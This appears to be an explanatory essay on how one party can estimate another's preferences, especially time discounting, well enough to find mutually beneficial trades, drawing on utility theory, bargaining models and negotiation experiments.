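# Modelling another party's preferences well enough to trade with it: methods and limits

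## What a party needs to know about the other before they can trade

Two parties can both gain from a trade when they value the same things differently. A farmer who needs cash before the harvest can sell grain in advance to a merchant who is willing to wait for it, and two heirs can divide a house full of furniture so that each gets the pieces they care about. Neither party can see the other's preferences, so each has to estimate them in limited time from what the other says and does. Economists, game theorists and negotiation researchers have all studied this problem.

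### Utility, reservation values and surplus

The usual object is a utility function, a numerical summary of what a party prefers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Not every pattern of preference fits into such a summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists conditions under which one exists, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. The conditions concern prospects, which are lists of possible consequences with a probability for each. The party must rank all prospects, and the ranking must never run in a circle. If it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good to it as Q. And if it likes P at least as much as Q, it must still do so after someone blends both with the same third prospect in the same proportion. A party that meets these conditions ranks prospects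 as if it gave each consequence x a utility u(x) and computed

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the average utility weighted by probability. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so a score of 10 for one party and 8 for another does not mean that the party with 10 is better off.

Most deals settle several issues at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty. A common simplification, additive utility, treats the utility of the whole deal as a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with one term for each issue. This makes estimation far easier, because an observer can study the issues one at a time, but it rules out interactions between issues, which people's preferences do have. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports a study in which people planned five Saturday nights. With every other night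 spent at home, 89 percent preferred a fancy French dinner on the third weekend to one on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51 percent did. Under additive utility, the lobster dinner could not have affected the choice, because both plans included it.

A party refuses any deal that gives it less than its reservation value, the utility it gets if there is no deal. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off, so a deal that leaves both parties above their reservation values is a Pareto improvement on having no deal. The surplus is the two parties' total gain over having no deal. Adding their gains requires a common unit, such as money or a good delivered today.

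### Why one exchange rate is often enough

To trade, a party needs to know much less about the other than a full utility function, which ranks every possible outcome. Suppose one person would give up as many as 4 apples for a pear, and another would part with a pear for as few as 2. Both gain at any price between 2 and 4 apples. Neither has to know how the other feels about plums, or how much the other enjoys fruit. They only need to know about the rate at which each would exchange one good for the other, given what each already has. Some exchange will benefit both whenever these rates differ, but none will if they are equal. The person offering apples doesn't need to know the other's exact rate, only that the other would accept 3 apples for a pear.

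Decision theorists can represent such partial knowledge formally, using preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one party can use the same mathematics to reason about another's preferences when it knows only some of them, even if the other party's preferences are complete.

The difference in rates can have many sources. Ord's *Moral Trade* starts from the familiar cases of different resources, tastes or needs and extends the idea to different moral views. Two people who disagree about what is good can exchange favours so that each thinks the world has improved. The parties may also differ in patience, which is why their preferences over time are worth estimating.

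A discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility that arrives one period later, and usually lies between 0 and 1. Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937 adds up utility over dates:

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here cₖ is what the person consumes k periods from now and δ is the discount factor. This is additive utility again, with dates in place of issues and powers of δ as the weights. Economists call this exponential discounting because the same factor applies to every period. It keeps preferences consistent over time, so someone who prefers the later and larger of two rewards still prefers it as both dates approach.

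Many people discount the future inconsistently. Frederick and colleagues describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern. In one version, a unit at delay t is worth 1/(1 + αt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Economists often use a simpler form, present bias, which multiplies the value of everything later than today by an extra factor β, below 1. A unit k periods away is then worth βδᵏ, where δ is the ordinary discount factor per period.

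Salonen and Vartiainen (2008) note that players with different discount factors trade off present and future payoffs at different rates, which can allow exchanges that benefit both. A small example shows how little one player needs to know about the other to make such an exchange.

### Ana, Ben and a project that pays twice

Ana's yearly discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.70. They have equal shares in a project that pays 10 units now and 10 in three years, so each expects 5 units at each date. A unit in three years is worth 0.95³ = 0.857 of a present unit to Ana and 0.70³ = 0.343 to Ben. Their reservation values, which are what their shares are worth to them without a deal, are therefore 5 + 5 × 0.857 = 9.29 for Ana and 5 + 5 × 0.343 = 6.72 for Ben.

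Ana then gives Ben 3 of her present units for all 5 of his later ones. She ends up with 2 units now and 10 later, worth 10.57 to her. He has 8 now and none later, worth 8.00 to him. Both gain about 1.3, although the project pays the same as before. Ben's later units are worth 1.72 to him and 4.29 to her, so any price between the two benefits both, and the difference of 2.57 is the surplus.

Ana has only an estimate of Ben's discount factor, 0.70, but the deal can tolerate some error. At a price of 3, Ben gains as long as 5δ³ is less than 3, so his true factor must be below about 0.84. In terms of yearly interest, Ana assumes Ben discounts at 43 percent a year, and her offer still works if the true rate is as low as about 19 percent. If Ben is even less patient than she estimated, he still accepts, but she pays more than she had to. This margin is useful because published estimates of people's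 discount rates range from below zero to infinity.

The margin depends on how much of the surplus Ana tries to keep.

| Price Ana pays today | Ana's gain | Ben's gain if his factor is 0.70 | Ben gains if his factor is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.93 |

At a price of 2 she keeps most of the gain, but an error of 0.04 in her estimate is enough to prevent the trade. Offering the other party a more generous price would leave room for a larger error.

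Ana also doesn't need to know why Ben discounts so heavily. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring utility sooner for its own sake. Ben may dislike waiting, or he may be perfectly patient but believe that he has a 30 percent chance each year of being gone, which gives the same 0.343. In either case his time horizon, or how far ahead outcomes still count for him, is short, and today's price is the same.

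The reason a party discounts later payments matters once the dates move. Suppose Ana deals with Carl, who has the same yearly discount factor as she does, 0.95, but also a present bias of β = 0.4. He values a unit in three years at 0.4 × 0.857 = 0.343 of a unit today, just as Ben does, and would take the same price today. But if the two payments fall one year and four years from now, Ben still values the later unit at 0.343 of the earlier one, while Carl values it at 0.857 because neither payment is immediate. That is also Ana's rate, so she and Carl have nothing to gain by trading. Ana therefore needs to know only one exchange rate for a single exchange, but more than that for an agreement with several dates.

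### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic rests on three assumptions: utility is linear in the number of units, delivery is certain, and neither party has better credit elsewhere. Frederick and colleagues treat failures of all three as distortions of measured discount rates, but such failures can also turn a good trade into a bad one.

Linear utility means that the tenth unit at a given date is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben use up their units as they arrive and that n units at one date have a utility of √n. Ben's share is then worth 3.00 to him with no deal and 2.83 after the swap, while Ana's falls from 4.15 to 4.13. The exchange that helped both now hurts both, because it leaves Ben with nothing in three years and Ana short today. A smaller exchange still helps both. If Ana gives 1 unit now for 2 later, Ben rises to 3.04 and Ana to 4.27. The parties'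 exchange rates depend on what they currently hold, so a large trade changes those rates.

Outside credit changes the reservation values. If both can borrow and lend freely at 10 percent a year, Ben can raise 3.76 units today against his 5 later ones, so he has no reason to take 3 from Ana. Ana can turn 3.76 units into 5 by lending them to anyone. The only price both would accept is then 3.76, and neither gains by trading with the other rather than with someone else. In real credit markets, people usually borrow at higher rates than they earn on savings. If Ben has to pay 20 percent to borrow while Ana earns only 4 percent on savings, his best alternative rises from 6.72 to 7.89, and a price of 3 is still slightly better for him. There is also evidence that people overlook the option of using credit. Frederick and colleagues observe that the discount rates people reveal in experiments are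 far above market interest rates, which should not happen if respondents were considering what they could borrow or earn. It may therefore be more useful for Ana to ask which credit options Ben is considering than to find out which ones are available to him.

At a price of 3, Ana expects to lose from the deal if she thinks Ben is less than about 70 percent likely to deliver his later units.

Under these assumptions, people do find the trade. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) reports an experiment with 204 participants at Princeton. Pairs played a game over many rounds, and in each round they either coordinated, so that one player earned 6 points and the other 1, or both earned nothing. To simulate patience, the experimenters gave each player a fixed probability of continuing to earn after each round, which affects expected payoffs in the same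 way as a discount factor. Players could chat before the game began. In 93 percent of the later games between a player with a factor of 0.9 and one with a factor of 0.3, the impatient player collected the 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player collected them from then on, as with Ana and Ben.

Taking turns, with the impatient player first, would have brought that player an expected 6.9 points and the patient one 33.7. If the impatient player instead goes first for two rounds and then gives way for good, the figures rise to 7.9 and 50.5. With discount factors of 0.4 and 0.3, there was much less to gain, and only 22 percent of games followed this pattern. Agranov and colleagues show that people readily see how to use a difference in patience, but not how well they would discover one, because the participants knew both discount factors from the start. Lehrer and Pauzner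 (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that trading payoffs across time enlarges what two players can jointly achieve, but that many of these plans cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are.

### Which preferences are easy to trade between

In the example, Ana gains the equivalent of 2.5 present units for each present unit's worth that Ben gives up (0.857 divided by 0.343). This ratio is a fair measure of how promising a trade between two parties is. If it is 1, there is no trade to make. The larger it is, the more wrong the proposer can be about the counterpart and still propose a price that suits both.

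When two parties' utility functions are nearly independent, either can be served with almost no loss to the other, so they can trade without knowing each other's preferences with any precision. For example, a farmer wants a good crop and a beekeeper wants flowering hedges. Hedges along the edges of the field displace very little of the crop, so the farmer can give the beekeeper most of what she wants for a small payment. Two people who want different colours on the same wall are in the opposite position, because every patch that goes to one is lost to the other.

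Two parties' preferences can each be independent of a third party's and still conflict with each other. The farmer can easily please either the beekeeper or an archaeologist who wants the edges of the field left bare, but those two are in direct conflict. Anyone looking for partners therefore has to compare preferences pair by pair.

Simple preferences are easier to work out than elaborate ones, and so easier to satisfy. A party that values each additional unit of something as much as the last is also easier to trade with than one with sharply diminishing returns, which may already have enough. Trade is hardest between parties whose preferences are directly opposed, as when one wants more of something to exist and the other wants less. Each would prefer a counterpart that did nothing to one that pursued even a mixture of both aims. They can offer each other little except restraint, and an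 offer to hold back in exchange for something can start to resemble a threat.

### Counterparts who do not maximise

The discussion so far has assumed that the counterpart has a utility function, even if a hidden one. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned whether people use one when they face complex choices. The classical account requires a person to value every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, where outcomes are uncertain, know the odds. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing ability people actually have. His economics dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the chooser's limits in both knowledge and computation.

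In Simon's model, a person looks for an option that is good enough. A man selling his house, for example, may accept the first offer of at least $15,000. That threshold is his aspiration level, which rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Someone with several goals, such as salary, climate and pleasant work when choosing a job, has a separate minimum for each and accepts an option that meets them all. Simon argued that such a person does not in general have a set of weights for comparing the goals.

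If an observer fits additive utility weights to a counterpart who has only minimum requirements, the weights will look reasonable but mislead. They will imply that enough extra salary makes up for a bad climate, when the counterpart will turn down a job with a bad climate at any salary on offer.

The reservation value also becomes less reliable. Simon worked out the minimum price the house seller should accept if the seller had unlimited ability to calculate. On each day, it equals the price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offers and acts optimally afterwards. To compute it, he needs the probabilities of all the offers that might come on every later day. A real seller does not have these, so he starts high and adjusts as offers come in. A counterpart's walk-away point may therefore rest on a rough guess about its alternatives, and it can shift during a negotiation even if what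 the counterpart wants stays the same.

The party doing the estimating has the same limits, but Simon's idea is more encouraging here. He examined two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could be played in roughly 10²⁴ ways. By searching for a line that clearly wins rather than the best line, he needed to consider fewer than 100 variations in each position. Ana's task is somewhat similar, because she needs only a price that leaves both of them better off, and a wide range of prices would do that.

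### Evidence, and what it can predict

Ana can learn how patient Ben is in several ways. He may tell her that he needs money now, though he can say so even if it isn't true. She can offer him a choice between 3 units today and 5 in three years. She may find out that he borrowed at 40 percent last year, which suggests impatience unless he was paying for an emergency. She can also use his replies during bargaining. If he takes every offer that benefits him, and he refuses 2 units today in exchange for 5 in three years but accepts 3, then his yearly discount factor lies between 0.74 and 0.84.

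That last condition is demanding. If Ben's factor is 0.70, he would gain from a price of 2, but he might still refuse it because he expects Ana to raise her offer. His preferences are the same whether he accepts or refuses. To infer his preferences from his actions, or predict his actions from his preferences, Ana needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices. If the rule is wrong, she will infer the wrong preferences from good evidence, and she can mispredict what he does next even when she knows his preferences.

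The rule people follow when they negotiate can be far from maximising utility. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied more than 100 negotiations between people in two realistic scenarios, one with five issues and one with six. Aspiration adaptation theory comes from the economist Reinhard Selten and builds on Simon's ideas. It describes a negotiator who sorts goals by urgency, tries to bring the most urgent one up to a good-enough level, then turns to the next, and retreats on one of them if they cannot all be met. A utility function could have been constructed for these scenarios with some effort, but the overwhelming majority of people negotiated along the lines Selten described. Rosenfeld and Kraus had to infer the strategies from records of the sessions, so some cases may allow another reading. Still, even a perfect table of such a negotiator's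 utilities would not show which issue the person would raise first or where they would first concede.

Predicting another party's answers without knowing its preferences is also not enough to find trades that benefit both. Ana might notice that Ben always settles halfway between the two opening offers, and use this to predict his answer quite accurately while knowing nothing about his patience. She could then get him to agree to a price of 1.5, at which he loses, or miss a larger exchange that would have made both better off.

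## Asking the other party what it wants

The most direct way for Ana to find out how Ben values the project's two payments is to ask him. Negotiators often don't ask, because they think they already know the answer.

### The fixed-pie assumption

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption, because two people dividing a pie can gain only at each other's expense. A negotiator who assumes this has little reason to ask questions, because if Ben wants the opposite of what Ana wants, she can work out his preferences from her own.

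The assumption can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a company and a new employee are negotiating her salary, her starting date and the city she will work in. If she cares most about the salary and the company cares most about the date, she can give way on the date and the company on the salary. A negotiator who misses this makes what Thompson and Hastie call a fixed-sum error. If both sides want the same city but each believes the other wants a different one, they make an incompatibility error. The two errors turned out to be unrelated, so a negotiator who spots a good exchange may still overlook an issue on which both sides agree.

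Negotiators who wrongly assume that their interests conflict (an incompatibility error) can "compromise" on a city that neither wanted. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such outcomes. Thompson's later textbook, *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, reports that negotiators failed to notice a compatible issue about half the time and agreed on something worse for both about a fifth of the time. Some settled for the worse outcome even though they knew their interests were compatible, so better information would not have prevented every case.

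Negotiators can correct the assumption quickly. Thompson and Hastie found that most learning happens in the first few minutes, and that those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), they report that beliefs formed in the first five minutes predicted the outcome, but beliefs held before the negotiation did not. Early learners may also be better negotiators in other ways, so to find out whether information itself helps, an experimenter has to change how much of it the parties exchange.

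### What exchanging information does

*Information exchange in negotiation* (Thompson, 1991) reports two experiments with pairs of negotiators. In the first, both members of a pair gave information about their interests, or both asked for it. In the second, Thompson told only one member to give or ask for information, and the other received no instructions about communication. Both giving and asking made negotiators' judgments of the other party more accurate and led to better agreements for the pair, even when only one member did so. Negotiators who gave information earned no less than their opponents.

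That last result matters because people keep quiet out of fear that the other side will exploit what it learns. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2000) observes that many negotiators expect competition and therefore believe they should hide both their reservation price and how much they want a deal. *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* (Weingart, Thompson and colleagues, 1990) also found that the amount of information a party provided did not affect its share of the outcome. But Thompson's negotiators were exchanging information about their interests, so the finding does not show that revealing a reservation price is equally safe.

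Whether sharing information helps the parties understand each other can depend on their motives. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) compared pairs with cooperative motives to pairs in which each person looked after their own interests. The self-interested pairs shared little information, and sharing more was linked to judging the other side accurately only in the cooperative pairs. Negotiating as a team seems to help. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that when at least one side was a team, the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately, although teams of friends did worse than teams of people who were not friends.

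### Asking compared with imagining

Another common piece of advice for negotiators is to put themselves in the other party's shoes. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux, Gilin and White, 2008). In one experiment, people negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so no deal was possible on price alone. But the seller would later need a job, and the buyer needed staff. When the researchers asked participants to imagine what the other side was thinking, 76 percent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 54 percent when they asked them to imagine the other side's feelings and 39 percent when they gave neither instruction.

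Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), doubted that imagining the other side's perspective had told those negotiators anything new. It might have made them more cooperative, or reminded them to use what they already knew. Testing the advice on buyers and sellers is also a problem because researchers know in advance that the two sides see things differently. Anything that stops people from projecting their own views will therefore improve their guesses, even if they have learned nothing about the person opposite.

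Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments, using a range of tasks, to test whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. Of 336 people who read about the tasks beforehand, 68 percent predicted that it would. In the first 15 experiments, which used standard tests such as reading emotions from photographs of faces, people who tried to take the other's perspective were slightly less accurate than people who received no instruction. In nine more, participants predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or of strangers they had just met, and taking the other's perspective again did not improve accuracy.

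The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. They discussed the answers in words, so the predictors still had to convert them into ratings.

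| Method | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, of 20 | Believed exactly right, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice of method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's view | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking reduced the average error by 40 percent, even though the couples had been together for ten years on average. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated. Similarly, a negotiator who learns that a supplier cares about delivery dates has learned little about its view of warranties.

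Participants could barely tell how well they were doing. Those who imagined their partner's view were as confident as those who had asked, and everyone greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right. Ana therefore can't use her own confidence to decide whether she has asked enough.

The experiment tested asking under ideal conditions, because the partners had no reason to mislead each other and the questions matched the later test exactly. An ordinary conversation can reveal much less. In another of the experiments, pairs of MBA students acted out a 20-minute performance review between a manager hoping for promotion and the partner evaluating that manager. Each student then guessed how likely the other thought the promotion was. The guesses were off by more than 20 percentage points on average, whether or not the students had tried to see the other's side.

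This is consistent with the petrol station result. A buyer who wonders what the seller is thinking may be more likely to ask what he plans to do after the sale, in which case imagining the seller's thoughts would help by prompting questions.

### When talk is worth listening to

Ben has something at stake when Ana asks him about the project. His answer is cheap talk, meaning that giving it doesn't in itself make him worse off or bind him. It can still be informative if he would do worse by misleading her.

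Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their main example, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action. The listener wants the action to match the number, while the speaker wants it to exceed the number by a fixed amount b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. The listener cannot believe an exact report, because a speaker whose reports were believed would always add b.

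A vaguer report can be credible. If b is 0.1, the speaker can truthfully say whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the listener responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two messages. Speakers with any other number do better by telling the truth. No equilibrium conveys finer detail. When b is 0.01, the speaker can distinguish up to seven ranges, and when it is 0.25 or more, nothing he says is informative.

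This suggests that the more the parties' interests conflict, the coarser Ana's questions should be. She can learn something by asking whether Ben needs money this year, but if she asks for his discount factor to two decimal places, he will probably distort it in his favor.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons applied the idea to bargaining in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989). A buyer and a seller first say whether they are keen to trade, and then each names a price. A buyer who claims to be keen can expect to pay more, but the seller is also less likely to give up on the negotiation. Buyers with a lot to gain prefer to say they are keen, because keeping the seller in the negotiation matters more to them than the price. Buyers with little to gain care more about the price and prefer not to, so the seller learns something from what a buyer says.

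### Rankings are safer to ask for than limits

How far Ana can trust Ben's answers also depends on what she asks about. Suppose they have to divide ten days' use of a workshop and a van. Each spreads 100 points over the ten workshop days and ten van days. Ana gives each workshop day 7 points and each van day 3, and Ben does the reverse. Each gets 50 points if they split both equally, but 70 if Ana takes the workshop and Ben takes the van for all ten days.

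Ben would hurt himself by reversing his ranking. If he claimed to have the same preferences as Ana, she would see nothing to exchange, they would split everything in half, and he would lose 20 points. But he can gain by keeping his true ranking and understating how much he prefers the van. Suppose he says he values the van only slightly more than the workshop, and they divide the days so that their reported scores are equal. He then gets the van and almost two days in the workshop as compensation. His true score rises to about 75 and Ana's falls to about 58.

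Ana can reasonably believe the order in which Ben ranks the issues, but she should be more sceptical about the weights he gives them. Even the ranking can sometimes mislead, because a negotiator may pretend to care about an issue so as to get a concession in return for giving it up. This works best when both sides secretly want the same thing on that issue. Ana is less exposed to the trick if Ben states his preference on each issue before he hears hers.

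Asking Ben for his reservation value offers no such protection. In the project example, his five later units are worth 1.72 present units to him and 4.29 to Ana. If he says he won't take less than 4 and she believes him, she gives him at least 4 present units instead of 3, so he gains at least one unit at her expense. His only risk is that he asks for more than 4.29 and loses the trade.

### Why people exaggerate their patience

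Patience affects how much of a surplus a party can get, even when the surplus is available today. Ariel Rubinstein showed why in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a surplus of 1. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts it or waits one period and makes a counter-offer. They alternate until someone accepts. Each period of delay multiplies a player's payoff by that player's discount factor, d₁ or d₂.

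Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when she proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when he does. Player 2 accepts as long as he gets what waiting would be worth to him, d₂y, so player 1 offers exactly that and x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

If Ana goes first with a discount factor of 0.95 and Ben's is 0.70, she keeps 0.90 of the surplus and he gets 0.10. If she believes his is also 0.95, she offers him 0.49. Ben gains almost two-fifths of the surplus by convincing her that he is patient.

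These are yearly factors, so each round of bargaining would take a year. With faster rounds, the advantage of going first disappears, but most of the advantage of patience remains. If Ana and Ben could exchange offers every day, his share would be about 0.13 if he were impatient and 0.50 if he were as patient as she is.

When the parties are trading payments at different dates, Ben gains by exaggerating his patience only up to a point. He is selling his later units, so the more patient he seems, the more he seems to value them. Suppose the two settle halfway between the lowest price he appears to accept and the highest she would pay. If he admits that his discount factor is 0.70, the price is 3.0. If he convinces her that it is 0.90, his lowest price appears to be 3.65 and they settle at 3.97. But if he claims 0.95, his rate appears to match hers and they have no reason to trade.

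Ana is buying later units, so she has reasons to misreport her discount factor in both directions. She would like Ben to think that later payments mean little to her, because that would lower the price, and that she can wait as long as necessary for a deal. One discount factor governs both, so if she says that money in three years is almost worthless to her and that she is in no hurry to close, Ben has good reason to doubt one of the statements.

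### What it costs to keep up the pretence

Ben can also back up his claim to be patient by refusing an offer and waiting. This is no longer cheap talk, because the delay makes his eventual share worth less to him. Suppose that Ana eventually believes him and they then split the surplus as two equally patient players would. After a year's delay, his share would be worth 0.36 to him today, compared with 0.10 if he had admitted the truth. It would still be worth 0.12 after four years and would fall below 0.10 only in the fifth, so he could gain from pretending even if Ana took four years to believe him.

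Rubinstein studied this situation in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), where the responder is either patient or impatient and only he knows which. The game has many equilibria because the proposer can interpret a refusal in almost any way. Rubinstein narrowed them down by assuming that the proposer takes a refusal and counter-offer as a sign of patience if they would benefit only a patient player. The proposer then immediately offers enough to satisfy a patient player if she thinks patience is likely, and an impatient one accepts it too. If she thinks impatience is likely, she makes a lower offer that only an impatient player would accept, and a patient one refuses it and settles in the next round.

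In a simplified version with the same numbers, Ana can offer Ben 0.49, which he accepts whether or not he is patient, and keep 0.51. Or she can offer 0.36, which is just enough that an impatient Ben gains nothing by pretending to be patient for a year. If he accepts, she keeps 0.64. If he is patient, he refuses, and she gets 0.49 a year later, which is worth 0.46 to her today. The lower offer is better for her if she thinks there is more than about a 28 percent chance that he is impatient.

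Ben gains a good deal from her uncertainty. Even when she makes the lower offer, he gets 0.36, compared with the 0.10 he would have got if she had known his factor. What she can learn from a refusal depends on the offer. Ben would turn down 0.10 whether or not he was patient, if he expected a refusal to make him look patient, so she learns nothing from that refusal. If he turns down more than 0.36, she has evidence that he can wait. They both lose part of the surplus because of the delay.

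### Honest answers that are still wrong

Ben may also mislead Ana without meaning to. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may say they care more about relationships than income and still choose the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. Choices can mislead too, since someone who leaves a seatbelt unfastened may only be inattentive. If Ben's words and choices conflict, Ana knows that at least one of them is a poor guide to his preferences, but not which one.

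People with present bias can mislead while being truthful. If Ana asks Carl, the present-biased counterpart from the earlier example, to choose between payments in one year and in four years, he will honestly say that he is happy to wait for the later one, but he will no longer be willing to wait when the first payment arrives.

Some people have never worked out what they want, like Simon's house seller, whose minimum price is a guess. If Ana presses such a person for a figure, she will probably get one, and it will look just as precise as one based on careful thought.

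Ana could fill gaps in Ben's answers by assuming that he is like her, but people differ too much for that to work well. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life and other features. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only about 61 percent of the time (a correlation of 0.22). The choice made by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. They did not establish that it could recover a particular individual's preferences, so Ana could use it to make a sensible first guess based on people in general, but she would then have to correct that guess using Ben's own answers.

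### An order for the questions

Ana can begin by telling Ben how she ranks the issues, since Thompson found that one side's openness was enough to improve the outcome. She should not reveal her reservation value. She should then ask Ben questions, starting with those that give him the least reason to lie.

1. Which of these issues matters most to you, and which matters least? The best time to ask is in the first few minutes, before anyone has made an offer, and the order is enough.
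2. What would you like on each issue? Ben should answer before Ana states her own preference, so that they notice any issue on which they agree.
3. Is there anything that would rule out a deal? A counterpart with minimum requirements can answer this more accurately than a question about how much salary would make up for a bad climate.
4. What do you need the money for, and when? A bill with a due date is something Ana can check.
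5. What will you do if we don't reach an agreement? The answer shows which alternatives Ben is actually considering, and some of them, such as a loan, have a known price.
6. How many units today would be as good to you as 5 in three years? It is best to ask this before Ben knows whether Ana wants to buy later units or sell them. A seller gains by naming a high figure and a buyer by naming a low one, so someone who doesn't know which he will be has less reason to shade his answer. If he is obviously short of cash, he will guess.

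A direct question about his lowest price can wait until the end, and Ana should treat the answer as an opening offer.

Ana can learn little from how Ben looks or sounds when he answers. In one of the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people watched ten videos of someone answering a personal question, half of them truthfully. On average they judged 4.9 correctly, no better than chance, but thought they had got 6.4 right. According to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, people also mostly explain a counterpart's behaviour by personality, although the counterpart's bargaining position largely determines it. If Ben holds out for a high price because he has another lender, Ana may conclude that he is stubborn.

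She will learn more from comparing Ben's answers with one another. She should be suspicious if he says every issue is a top priority, or if he claims to be in no hurry but keeps asking for a larger payment up front. She can also ask the same question later in different words. If his answer changes in a way that would get him a better price, he is probably bargaining. If it changes in no particular direction, he may not know what he wants, and she will learn more by offering him a choice between real payments at different dates than by asking another question.

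## Measuring how the other party weighs sooner against later

Economists have several ways to estimate a person's discount factor from their choices between earlier and later payments. But even a patient person may take the earlier payment because they doubt the later one will arrive, have debts to pay, or find the comparison difficult.

### Price lists

A price list is a series of choices between a fixed payment now and an increasingly large payment later. Ana could offer Ben $100 today or $110 in a year, then $100 today or $120 in a year, and so on up to $200. Most people who start by choosing the earlier payment switch to the later one at some point. If Ben switches between $120 and $130, Ana can assume that $125 in a year is about as good to him as $100 today. That gives a yearly discount factor of 100/125, or 0.80.

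Most researchers measure patience by having people choose between sums of money at different dates. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 222 publications and found that more than 60 percent used this method.

To make a price list incentive-compatible, the experimenter picks one row at random and pays whatever the person chose in it. Any row might count, so Ben does best to answer each one as if it were the only one. Paying for every row would be worse, because his earlier winnings could affect his later choices. Strictly, the method works only if Ben would make the same choice in a row whether it was certain to count or only might, which is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Experiments suggest the method distorts answers very little.

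An experimenter can also ask Ben for a single figure, the smallest payment in a year that he would take instead of $100 today, and then draw an amount at random. If the draw is at least as high as Ben's figure, he gets the amount drawn in a year. Otherwise he gets $100 today. His figure determines whether he waits but not how much he receives for waiting, so he has no reason to inflate it. Methods that adapt each question to the previous answer are easier to manipulate because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a person can act impatient early on to get larger offers later.

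These safeguards work for a researcher who has no further business with Ben, but Ana will use his answers to set a price. Suppose she offers him 1 unit now against 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 3 units in three years, and pays out one of the 20 rows. If his discount factor is 0.70 and he answers as if it were 0.90, he loses about 0.2 units on average. But if she believes him, the price of his later units in the project rises from 3.0 to almost 4.0. To remove his incentive to misreport, Ana would have to make the stakes nearly five times as large, and the payments would then cost her more than the entire surplus. A price list, like a direct question, is more useful to her if Ben completes it before he knows he will be selling later units.

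### Diminishing value and attitudes to risk

The figure of 0.80 assumes that Ben's utility is linear. Suppose instead that it is the amount of money raised to the power 0.7, so that each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. Indifference between the two payments then means that

100^0.7 = δ × 125^0.7,

so δ is 0.8^0.7, or about 0.86. The same choice now implies that he discounts by 17 percent a year instead of 25.

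Researchers usually measure how quickly a person's utility flattens by offering gambles. Someone with the utility function above would accept a sure $37 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. Andersen and co-authors (2008) gave a sample of Danish adults both gambles and choices between sooner and later payments, then estimated patience and attitude to risk together. According to Cohen and colleagues, the estimated discount rate averaged about 10 percent a year. An earlier Danish study that assumed linear utility had found 28 percent.

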